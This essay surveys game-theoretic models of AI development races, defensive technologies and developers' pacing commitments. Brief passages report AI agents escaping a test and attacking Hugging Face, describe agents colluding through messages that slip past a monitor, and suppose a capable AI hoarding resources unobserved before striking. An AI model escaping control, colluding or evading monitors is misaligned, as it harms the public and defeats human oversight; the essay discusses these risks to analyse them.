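Safety work is too varied to fit in one category. Information security, which stops outsiders from stealing a developer's models and research, is the most like a fortification because it protects the developer's lead and cannot be used to attack anyone. But the same secrecy keeps rivals from seeing how the developer divides its effort, which makes its other safety work harder to identify.

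Testing a model before release belongs in the left-hand column. A little testing is worth the effort because it shows engineers what to fix, but more testing uses time and computing power that could have gone into the next model. Testing is at least fairly easy to recognise if the developer lets outsiders take part.

Alignment work tries to make systems do what their developers intend. It can also bring a commercial advantage, because customers prefer products that follow instructions. *Notes on risk compensation* discusses reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. This makes models more reliable, but it may also make some developers comfortable releasing more capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, models. A rival cannot tell whether a developer doing such work wants safety or sales.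 The work is a little like Egypt's anti-aircraft missiles in 1973, which were defensive weapons but protected its forces as they attacked.

### Who a safety measure protects

Most safety measures reduce the harm that a developer's own systems may do, which benefits everyone, whereas a fortification protects its owner against other people's armies.

Suppose that each of three developers has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe that would ruin all three, and that these risks are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 27 per cent. If one developer cuts its own risk to 1 per cent, the total falls to 20 per cent. That developer has removed nearly all the risk it controls, but the other two still expose it to a 19 per cent risk, and they benefit from its work as much as it does. Among ten such developers, the same cut by one would lower the total only from 65 to 62 per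 cent.

In this respect, a safety measure is more like restraint in Zagare's arms race than like a fort, and developers face the same temptation to free-ride on others.

This difference also helps, because a rival's safety work by itself makes a developer safer and requires no response. The dilemma among developers comes from speed. When one developer hurries, the others become more likely to lose the race and everyone faces a greater risk of an accident. Whether safety measures ease the dilemma therefore depends largely on how they affect developers' speed.

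### The first race model

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) built the model on which much of the later work on AI races is based. They assumed that the first true AI would be so powerful that only the winner's precautions would matter.

In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability that chance sets somewhere between 0 and *µ*, and each chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *s*, using the winner's own safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. A team doesn't mind who wins when *e* is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster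 when *e* is 1.

The number *µ* measures how much capability matters in the race. If *µ* is large, the teams' capabilities mostly decide who wins, and a team gains little by skimping on safety.

The simplest case is one in which no team knows any team's capability, including its own. All of them choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount, *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*. Against this, it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now faces an extra risk of *ε*. The gain and the loss balance when

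*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

Safety falls as enmity between teams rises and as more teams join the race. With more teams, each team is less likely to win, so it has less reason to worry about how safe its own AI would be.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know every team's. When enmity is 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster.

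| What each team knows | Two teams, *µ* = 1 | Five teams, *µ* = 1 | Two teams, *µ* = 4 | Five teams, *µ* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 8% | 33% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 23% | 45% |

Five teams are more dangerous than two in every row. But the reverse is true when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With *µ* at 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five.

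Knowledge of capabilities raises the danger because close rivals learn that they are close. When all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity, *e*. If it took more precautions than that, the second team would gain by taking fewer and overtaking it. With *e* at 1, a lead of 0.2 means a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 per cent chance of disaster. Teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, cannot react to a close race in this way, and theirs is always the safest of the three cases. But public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge if *e* and *µ* are both low. With two teams, *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 1, the chance of disaster is 42 per cent when capabilities are public and 56 per cent when each team knows only its own.

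Armstrong and colleagues recommended building trust between teams and encouraging them to merge. But they noted that secrecy, which can make a race safer, may also make trust harder to build.

The model is built on the assumption that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so all developers are in the left-hand column of Ray's table from the start. It also includes no way for a losing team to protect itself from the winner's mistakes.

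### When it helps to know a rival's progress

In that model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model a race between two states in which chance also affects who wins. A parameter, *m*, sets how decisive a lead is. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55 per cent of the time if *m* is 1 and 98 per cent if *m* is 20.

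When states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if the gap is wide and cut their precautions drastically if it is narrow. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. They also find that a race becomes more dangerous as the eventual loser's precautions matter more, because each side can rely partly on the other to avoid disaster. Assuming that the loser's precautions matter may suit AI better than the original assumption, since a developer that comes second can still release a dangerous system.

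A wide gap between competitors does not always make a race safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a lagging state will hold off from using a risky technology until it catches up, but only if the rivals are at most moderately hostile or the state is not very capable. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, in an earlier model by Stafford and co-authors, a wider gap lowers risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

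In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe development and unsafe development, which was faster but built up a risk to the player's own project. The researchers varied that risk and tested whether players responded mainly to it, to their own taste for risk or to their position in the race. They found that falling behind drove players to unsafe choices.

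*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a game of this kind from two companies to more than two, with language models as players. A safe round moves a company forward by 1 unit and an unsafe round by 1.5. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. In both experiments, the risk fell only on the company that took it, so the results are poor evidence of how anyone would treat a danger shared by all competitors.

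*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is more favourable to openness. In its model, two firms can change their speed of development at any time. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, advances steadily whatever they do. If either firm's capability exceeds the threshold, both risk a disaster that would end their profits. They can avoid this by "pacing", which means advancing no faster than the threshold does. If each sees the other's new capabilities only after a delay, pacing becomes harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

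This result conflicts less with the first race model than it seems to. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their precautions only once, so what they learn can tempt them to take fewer precautions but cannot help them respond if another team cheats. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond, and each paces itself partly because it expects the other to do the same. Real developers revise their plans all the time, so the second model is more realistic.

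### Safety gains spent on speed

In 2022, Robert Trager and four co-authors built a model to examine why a safety breakthrough might leave the world no safer. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains this possibility through risk compensation, in which people take more risks once an activity becomes safer. Seat belts may encourage faster driving, but they still save lives on balance. Among competing AI developers, the extra risk-taking can cancel the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

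Suppose competition leads developers to accept a 20 per cent chance of disaster, and each unit of performance adds 2 percentage points of risk. They build systems with 10 units of performance. Safety research then reduces the risk to 1.5 points per unit. If the developers stayed at 10 units, the chance of disaster would fall to 15 per cent, but competition leads them to raise performance to 13.3 units, which returns the chance to 20 per cent.

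Safety research helps more once developers reach a level of performance that they cannot practically exceed. If that limit is 15 units and safety research has cut the risk to 1 percentage point per unit, the chance of disaster is 15 per cent. Further safety research then has its full effect, because developers cannot offset it by raising performance. Oddly, small safety improvements may therefore do the most good among careless developers, who are already at the limit, and the least among moderately careful ones.

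Modeling Cooperation lists other exceptions. Safety insights that do not carry over to more powerful systems reduce risk, since developers can't use them to justify going further. Improving only the leader's safety can also help. A safety improvement could even raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that government subsidies for more careful developers do not reliably promote safety unless those developers are much more safety-conscious than their competitors.

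*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the effect in a model of three developers. The modelled period begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it is better than human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research. Reaching the end early improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any developer ruins all three. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower race is safer.

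Gan assumes that three developers racing at full speed have a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. This figure comes from a published scenario and is an illustration, not an estimate. The table shows what happens when safety research becomes more productive.

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe if speed stays the same | Share of computing spent on capability research | Chance of catastrophe after developers adjust |
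|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% |

The developers cancel 26 to 34 per cent of the safety gain by going faster, so most of it remains. Forcing each developer to use 25 per cent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 per cent, has a similar result. They raise the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking the computing power from their customers, but the chance of catastrophe still falls to 54 per cent.

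In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, faster safety progress makes developers more willing to hold back. Let *g* be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the fastest possible development. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's. A firm that develops only as fast as safety progresses gives up a fraction 1 − *g* of its possible growth. If it does this alone, it sacrifices (1 − *g*)*α*. If both firms do it, each also gains from the other's slower growth, so the net sacrifice is (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

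Suppose the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety. Pacing together can last only if that rate is at least as high as the first sacrifice, and constant racing is stable only if the rate is no higher than the second sacrifice. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at 0.5, pacing can last if the rate is 0.5 or more, and racing is stable up to a rate of 1. If *g* rises to 0.9, those limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

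The models' results differ because they represent safety progress differently. In Trager and Gan's model, it makes speed less dangerous, which gives developers a reason to go faster. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, it raises the pace at which firms can advance without any danger, so they lose less by staying behind the threshold. A safety advance that lets careful developers deploy good products sooner should therefore do more to slow a race than one that only makes recklessness less likely to cause harm.

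### More than two developers

Recent models differ on whether adding developers makes a race more dangerous. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, finds that the race is most dangerous with two developers. Each developer chooses how tightly to restrain its technology. Looser restraints make a technology more competitive, but if any developer's restraints are looser than an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe.

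Safety depends only on the least careful developer, so a developer that is more careful than its rivals weakens itself without making anyone safer. All developers therefore end up equally careful, at a level that depends only on the one keenest to win. As more developers join, being slightly less careful becomes less likely to beat every rival, but, as Polborn points out, the catastrophe it might cause remains just as bad for the developer that took the risk.

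Gan finds that more developers make the race more dangerous. The table compares the two models. For Polborn's model, it shows the lowest risk at which no developer would want to loosen its safety measures further, assuming that winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe and that risk rises at a constant rate as those measures loosen.

| Developers | Polborn, strength matters moderately | Polborn, strength is nearly decisive | Gan |
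|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 42% | 53% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 40% | 75% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 39% | 81% |
| 5 | 4.7% | 38% | 81% |

Polborn's own formula gives a steeper fall in the risk of catastrophe, to 32 per cent with five developers in the nearly decisive case, but it covers only very small changes in developers' restraints. At that point, a developer that loosened its restraints by 6 per cent would raise its chance of winning from 20 to 59 per cent and the risk of catastrophe only to 34 per cent, so the risk would not stay at 32 per cent. If larger changes are allowed, extra developers still reduce the risk, but only slightly.

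The result also assumes that the most any developer values winning stays fixed, but a newcomer may value it more than anyone already there. If a third developer joined two others and valued winning twice as much as they did, the risk in the nearly decisive case would rise from 42 to 56 per cent. Maximum recklessness is also stable in this model with any number of developers, because no developer gains by being careful alone.

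Much of the disagreement is about how the dangers from different developers combine. In Polborn's model, a second reckless developer adds nothing to the danger from the first. In the main version of Gan's model, each developer causes an equal share of a fixed total danger, so the more developers there are, the less each one's haste affects its own survival. In another version, each developer adds its own fixed amount of danger. Five developers then have no more incentive to race than two, but the total risk still rises with their number in the cases Gan calculates.

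*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a later paper that Polborn co-wrote, reaches a less hopeful result. It models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, they put a larger share into speed, and the risk of catastrophe rises.

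When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though building AGI has become an expected loss for the winner. Suppose that winning is worth 10 if there is no catastrophe, a catastrophe costs every firm 20, and AGI has a 40 per cent chance of causing one. The winner's expected payoff is then −2. A firm's expected payoff is −8 if a rival builds AGI, so each firm would still rather win. With three equal firms, each expects −6 from racing. A firm that drops out does better only if its departure lowers the chance of catastrophe below 30 per cent. If all three stopped together, each would get 0.

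The critical number also determines whether extra resources help. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes a catastrophe less likely when there are few firms and more likely when there are many. UChicago Harris (2026), the school where two of the three economists work, adds that if one firm can convincingly commit to a slower and safer course, its competitors should slow down too. In Gan's example, the competitors slow down only partly. If one of three developers almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs from 50 to 35 per cent of their computing power. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 57 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if a common rule held all three to the same limit.

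Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find in *AI Safety and Competition* that competing firms may release AI too early to gain the advantage of being first, especially if their technologies are similar, but may also delay release to learn from their rivals' experiments.

### Does talk of a race create the race?

Verity Harding, who directs the AI & Geopolitics Project at Cambridge University and was DeepMind's first global head of policy, objects to describing AI development as an arms race. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her view that AI has no finish line and that no nation will ever have "won". She argues that leaders who believe in a life-or-death race will follow the rule "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up", and so bring about the contest they fear. Cambridge economist Diane Coyle adds that the metaphor harms middle-sized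 powers by making their interest in AI look like a choice between two sides.

Harding's point about the finish line counts against *Racing to the Precipice*, in which the first team to finish decides everything. It counts for less against the newer models, because a race can start without a finish line as long as being ahead is profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms earn profits indefinitely and never finish, yet constant racing can still be stable. In Polborn's model, every developer ends up with a product, and the prize can be market share instead of a single victory.

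Martha Lane Fox, another contributor to the essays published by Harding's project, points to aviation, where strict testing and shared standards have coexisted with innovation. Safety is arguably a competitive advantage for airlines, because passengers can avoid an airline that crashes. But an AI catastrophe that struck everyone would leave no careful developer to benefit from its reputation, although customers might learn from smaller accidents to prefer careful developers.

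The charge that talk of a race is self-fulfilling is stronger, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows when it would be right. With *g* at 0.5, as in the earlier example, racing and pacing are both stable if the rate of disaster is between 0.5 and 1. Both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to, as in a stag hunt, so persuading them that they are in a race could start one. If the rate is below 0.5, a firm gains by racing even against a rival it expects to pace, so changing the language would achieve nothing. Dasdan (2025) argues in *The Tragedy of Productivity* that AI development is always in a position like this, because of incentives, not culture. That claim is too strong if the firms believe the danger is high.

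Talk of an AI race already affects policy. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) treats the race as real and says that those willing to abandon safety may win it. But it also notes that critics of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. It warns that officials could accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was to fall behind.

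A rival's determination to continue is also not enough to justify staying in the race. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes the belief that "if we don't build it, they will" and invites readers to enter their own estimates of the chance of doom. The three-firm example above shows why such estimates matter. A firm that thought its departure would cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 to 25 per cent would do better to leave, even if both of the others carried on.

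## Can defences protect everyone from the least careful AI developer?

A developer that leaves a race or slows down is still exposed to whatever the other developers build. Defences outside the developers' control, such as secure software and early detection of epidemics, could limit the harm from any developer, including the least careful.

In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, turned this idea into a programme called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants people to speed up technologies that are better at protecting than at destroying, without giving a central authority more power.

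He thinks these aims depend on each other. He argues in *d/acc* (2025) that people face a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a protector who takes control and never gives it up, when attack is easy, and that easy defence lets many powers live side by side without a protector. He also doubts that a central protector would be reliable, citing the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

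Many of the tools Buterin recommends, such as air filters and virus tests, are useless for attack. In Jervis's terms they are easy to distinguish from offensive arms, so one country can buy them without alarming another. AI that finds flaws in software is an important exception, because it helps whoever uses it first.

### Making attacks unprofitable

Naci Cankaya, who works on ways to verify what AI hardware is doing, argued in May 2026 that a world of many powers can be stable without an enforcer only if attacking is against each actor's own interest. Either blocking attacks or detecting and punishing them can achieve this.

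Suppose an attacker gains 10 if it escapes detection and loses 20 if others catch it. An attack is then unprofitable on average if the chance of detection is above one third.

Cankaya points out that defenders can have the easier job when an attacker needs secrecy, because the attacker has to stay hidden at every step. Security experts often assume the reverse, as the IRA did when it told the British government, after trying to kill Margaret Thatcher in 1984, that "we have only to be lucky once". But if a secret attack takes ten steps and each carries a 10 per cent risk of detection, the defenders will notice it 65 per cent of the time. Large attacks also tend to involve more people, any of whom might expose them.

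This reasoning applies only to attackers that weigh the consequences, and only if the victims survive and can tell whom to punish. A very capable AI system might build up resources unobserved, then strike in a way that left nobody able to respond. Cankaya accepts that some human actors will attack out of spite or because they misjudge their own interests.

Accidents are a further difficulty because developers don't choose to cause them, though the prospect of paying for the damage could still make a careless developer more careful. Buterin favours legal liability for this reason, and suggests extending it to the owners of any equipment that an AI system takes over while causing a catastrophe. A data centre company would then have a reason to secure its equipment against any developer's AI.

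### Ten developers behind one defence

Suppose ten developers each have an independent 2 per cent chance per year of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster in a year is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. A defence that stops 90 per cent of such disasters, whatever their source, cuts each developer's chance to 0.2 per cent and the total to about 2 per cent.

That is the same risk a single developer would create with no defence. In this example, the defence reduces the risk as much as shutting down nine of the ten developers would, without needing any of them to agree.

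The result depends on some assumptions much more than on others.

| Situation | Chance of disaster per year |
|---|---|
| Ten developers, no defence | 18% |
| Ten developers, defence stops 90% of disasters | 2% |
| Same defence, but each developer's own risk triples | 6% |
| Same defence, but a quarter of disasters are of a kind it cannot stop | 6% |
| Same defence, but 100 developers | 18% |

The share of the danger that the defence removes depends little on whether the developers' risks are independent. If all ten risks had one common cause, so that either every developer failed or none did, the total risk would be 2 per cent without the defence and 0.2 per cent with it, which is still a reduction of nine tenths.

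The assumption that the defence stops disasters "whatever their source" matters far more. If a quarter of disasters are of a type the defence can't stop, even a perfect defence against the rest leaves a yearly risk of 5 per cent. Improving existing defences would then achieve little.

The third row allows for developers that take more risks because they feel protected, as in some race models. The last row resembles the problem of combined rivals, in which a defence that is good enough against a few rivals is too weak against many. Risk also grows with time, as it does with the number of developers, so a risk of 2 per cent a year adds up to about 18 per cent over a decade.

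The example also treats disasters as accidents, whereas a deliberate attacker can look for gaps and keep trying. An attacker that can try ten times, with a 10 per cent chance of success each time, has a 65 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders have a 50 per cent chance of catching and stopping the attacker after each failed attempt, that probability falls to 18 per cent. Defences against deliberate attack therefore need to identify the attacker as well as block the attempt.

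### The weakest link

Real developers differ in how careful they are. Suppose nine of the ten each have a yearly risk of only 0.2 per cent and the tenth has a risk of 10 per cent. The total yearly risk is 11.6 per cent. If the nine careful developers halve their risk again, the total falls only to 10.8 per cent. A defence that stops 90 per cent of all disasters cuts the total from 11.6 to 1.2 per cent, because it also stops most disasters from the developer that causes most of the risk.

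Research on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, suggests that adding up each developer's risk could miss risks that arise when their systems interact. Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, argue that agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. They might, for example, collude through messages that look innocent even to a monitor that reads every one. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) adds that one weak agent can compromise a whole system, however safe the others are.

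Both works concern agents that deal directly with one another, so they do not show that one careless company makes every other company's AI unsafe. But agents from different developers increasingly interact online, and the number of possible pairs of developers grows faster than the number of developers, from 45 pairs with ten developers to 190 with twenty. If each pair carried an independent yearly risk of 0.1 per cent, the total yearly risk from interactions would be about 4 per cent with ten developers and 17 per cent with twenty.

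Testing every developer's system separately would miss the risks that come from combinations of agents. Protecting the target, such as a power station's control system, could still work, because that protection doesn't depend on which combination of agents is attacking.

### Attacks that no defence can stop

The case against relying on defence is that advanced AI might make possible a cheap weapon that could kill most people and that nobody can defend against. Suppose each organisation with that AI has a 0.1 per cent chance per year of using the weapon or letting it loose. The yearly risk is then about 1 per cent with ten organisations and about 63 per cent with a thousand. Every additional developer increases the danger to everyone, and good defences against other weapons do not reduce this risk.

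The number of developers would probably grow, because better methods keep making it cheaper to train a system of a given ability. Defenders would have to cover every route to catastrophe, because an attacker would need only one that they had missed. Limits on who can have the technology would become harder to enforce the longer governments waited to impose them. On this view, a government or a small group of governments should control the most dangerous capabilities before they spread, despite the danger of giving anyone that much power.

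If such a weapon is possible, this argument is very hard to answer. Some supporters of wide access to AI accept the argument's logic but doubt its premise. The technologist Ramez Naam, interviewed for *Plural AI Can Make Us Safer* (2026), argues that concentrated power is the greatest risk and that broad access gives defenders the tools they need. He says he would change his mind if he believed an AI model by itself could pose a material risk of extinction.

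The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that very powerful AI may arrive within a few years, before defences are ready. If liability rules proved too weak, he would support fitting industrial AI chips with a lock that needed signatures every week from three international bodies. Any of the three could withhold its signature to help cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two.

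This would be a limited kind of central enforcer. The lock would stop every chip or none, so its controllers could not exempt their own side. Buterin calls the measure a stopgap, because a task that needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop five years later. It would give people time to build defences, but would not solve the problem if some attack has no possible defence.

Another proposal is for careful developers to stay ahead of careless ones. The blogger Scott Alexander would prefer a global pause in AI development. If that fails, he argues in *Against SURA* (2026), the leading companies that take alignment seriously should pause together, use their joint lead for alignment research, and release their system just before a less careful company catches up.

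Buterin replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that this plan amounts to the same thing as openly racing for dominance, since in both cases people who think they are the good side rush to build a dangerous technology first. According to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026), he also argued that if several laboratories followed such a plan, each might see the others' decisions as dangerous, and an arms race could follow.

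If every laboratory raced to protect the world from the others, the result would be a security dilemma in its original form. Alexander's plan avoids this if the leading companies agree on which of them are careful and keep their promise to pause, but it fails if each company trusts only itself.

### Software, where more effort can first make things worse

Historical death rates from conflict are a poor guide to whether defence can keep up with AI. Some people are reassured that these rates show no long-run trend, but *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"* objects that they do not measure the offence-defence balance. For example, no country can block a large nuclear attack, yet none has suffered one.

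In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) find that in several kinds of conflict, when attackers and defenders both invest more, the extra investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later. For example, a wall along half a border does little good because an invader can go round it, so doubling its length to cover the whole border far more than doubles its value.

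In their model of software, a program contains *N* flaws. An attacker finds *A* of them and the defenders find and repair *D*, with each side searching at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defenders have missed, and the expected number is

*A*(*N* − *D*)/*N*.

Suppose there are 100 flaws and both sides get the same new tools, so that *A* and *D* rise together. The middle column below comes from Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula. The last column extends the formula to ten attackers that search independently, and shows how many flaws at least one of them can use.

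| Flaws each party finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws, one attacker | Usable flaws, ten attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 59 |
| 30 | 21 | 68 |
| 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 90 | 9 | 10 |
| 99 | 1 | 1 |

When defenders have weak tools for finding software flaws, ten attackers are far more dangerous than one, but when the tools are very good, the number of attackers hardly matters because there are almost no flaws left to find. Each repair also closes a flaw to every attacker at once. In contrast, the armies of several rivals add up however well a state defends itself. Software defence could therefore protect a world with many AI developers better than forts protect a country with many neighbours.

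The middle rows are the dangerous ones. As in the two-state model by Bressler and colleagues, moving only part of the way towards strong defence may be worse than not moving at all. Defenders can avoid this with a head start. If they find 90 flaws before a single attacker has found more than ten, the attacker can expect to have only one that still works.

Developers have tried to give defenders such a head start. In September 2026 OpenAI said it would at first limit the strongest cybersecurity abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). The head start lasts only until a less careful developer releases an equally capable model.

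The companies themselves expect the head start to be short. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in a letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks that use AI, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). But the signatories also wrote that AI was already helping defenders repair weaknesses that had built up over years, and they called the remaining time "the defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026).

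Garfinkel and Dafoe's model leaves out two practical problems. Programmers keep adding flaws, so defenders must find them faster than they appear, and a repair protects only the people who install it. In October 2026, a leak revealed a critical flaw in PHP, a language that many websites run on, a day before the repair was ready. In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expected that many neglected websites would never recover.

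However, the model assumes that when one side finds a flaw, the other side is no more likely to find it. If everyone uses similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders.

Defenders might also be able to avoid searching for flaws. CoinGape's *Vitalik Buterin Rejects Claim That AI Hacking Can Break Cybersecurity & Crypto* reports that Buterin thinks AI that can prove difficult theorems will be able to prove whole programs secure. He admits that someone first has to define "secure", and that a definition can run to more than a thousand lines and still miss something important. A proof would rule out every flaw the definition covers, but attackers would look for the ones it misses.

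Garfinkel and Dafoe think the pattern may apply to defence against drone swarms but probably not to missile defence, where more investment by both sides would not necessarily favour the defender in the end.

### Biological threats

Defenders might find every flaw in a program, but they cannot find every dangerous virus in advance. They can guard against infection through the much smaller number of routes by which viruses spread, of which Buterin considers the air the most important. Filters and ventilation work against many airborne diseases without anyone having to identify them first, and work equally well whether a disease comes from nature, a laboratory accident or an attack.

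An outbreak shrinks when each infected person passes the disease to fewer than one other on average. Suppose that number starts at 3. Filters that halve transmission would alone lower it to 1.5, and tests and masks that cut transmission by 40 per cent would alone lower it to 1.8. Together they would lower it to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out. A defence can therefore be worth building even if it looks inadequate on its own.

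But there is less evidence for biological defence on this scale than for software defence. Buterin's main illustration is an imagined outbreak in 2042, in which people can update their pocket air testers within a day of scientists identifying the virus, and instructions for making a vaccine follow within weeks. A software repair can reach computers worldwide in hours, but vaccines have to be manufactured and injected, and many people may refuse them. An attacker could also release several diseases at once, which would strain tests and vaccines much more than air filters.

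Biological defences can make an attack more tempting if only one side has them. A state may hesitate to release a contagious disease for fear that it will spread back to its own people, and a secret vaccine would remove that fear. A missile shield that only one country owns creates a similar problem. Sharing vaccines and developing defensive methods openly would avoid this, and Buterin recommends doing so for other reasons.

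Defences that protect everyone therefore seem more achievable in software than in biology, if people install patches quickly. In biology, cleaner air and faster detection would reduce the harm from many outbreaks, but nobody has shown that they could stop the worst ones.

### The cryptography warning of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, the rival companies OpenAI and Anthropic jointly warned that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies told the United States government first and consulted it on what to make public. They did not name the affected algorithms or publish their methods, and they restricted access to the findings.

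They described the weaknesses as no immediate threat to the public. The US National Security Agency had called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic speed up efforts to prevent cryptography attacks*. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that eight large companies, including the rivals Google, Microsoft and Amazon, also urged everyone to switch quickly to post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers. The official American standards for it use different mathematics and do not share the weaknesses.

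A warning without details was useful because a replacement already existed. Defenders can switch to the new standards without knowing what is wrong with the old ones, but an attacker needs the method. Other researchers still learn from the warning that there is a weakness to find. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, so others may well do the same, including some that would not report them.

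In July Anthropic had been much more open, publishing its attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, and on a weakened version of the widely used AES cipher. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that neither attack affected any system in use.

In a comment that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) published that month, the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could be no better time for AI to become good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old ones, unless AI breaks all the mathematical problems that the replacements depend on. The attack on HAWK shows that AI can weaken at least some post-quantum methods.

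Other governments have less reason to be reassured. The National Security Agency protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones. The Chinese and Russian governments cannot tell how much the agency has learned about the weaknesses, or whether it is using them. A rival state may therefore see secrecy that keeps a dangerous method from criminals as preparation for an attack.

That rival can respond without threatening anyone, because the new standards are public. OpenAI and Anthropic have brought forward their switch to these standards from several years away to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the danger seriously. Organisations that switch later will remain exposed for longer. If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching won't protect messages that somebody has already intercepted and stored.

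## How AI developers show restraint to their rivals

Rivals have to guess at whatever an AI developer keeps secret, including whether it has kept a promise to slow down. Opening its research to them would let them check, but it might also help them go faster. The leading American developers faced this problem in autumn 2026, after their heads had called for slower progress.

### The promises of September 2026

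According to *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 AI agents escaped from a test at OpenAI in July 2026. Hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share code. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were the attack and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

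Amodei does not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that they take enough time to make their models safe and that outsiders confirm it. He proposed three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators lasting access to its work, much like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
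3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Amodei calls this step the key to verifying any promise about pace, because the evaluators would check whether a company was keeping its commitments. The second step depends on other companies and partly on government help. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that companies could limit the computing power used for training, the nature of training runs, and the use of AI to improve AI.

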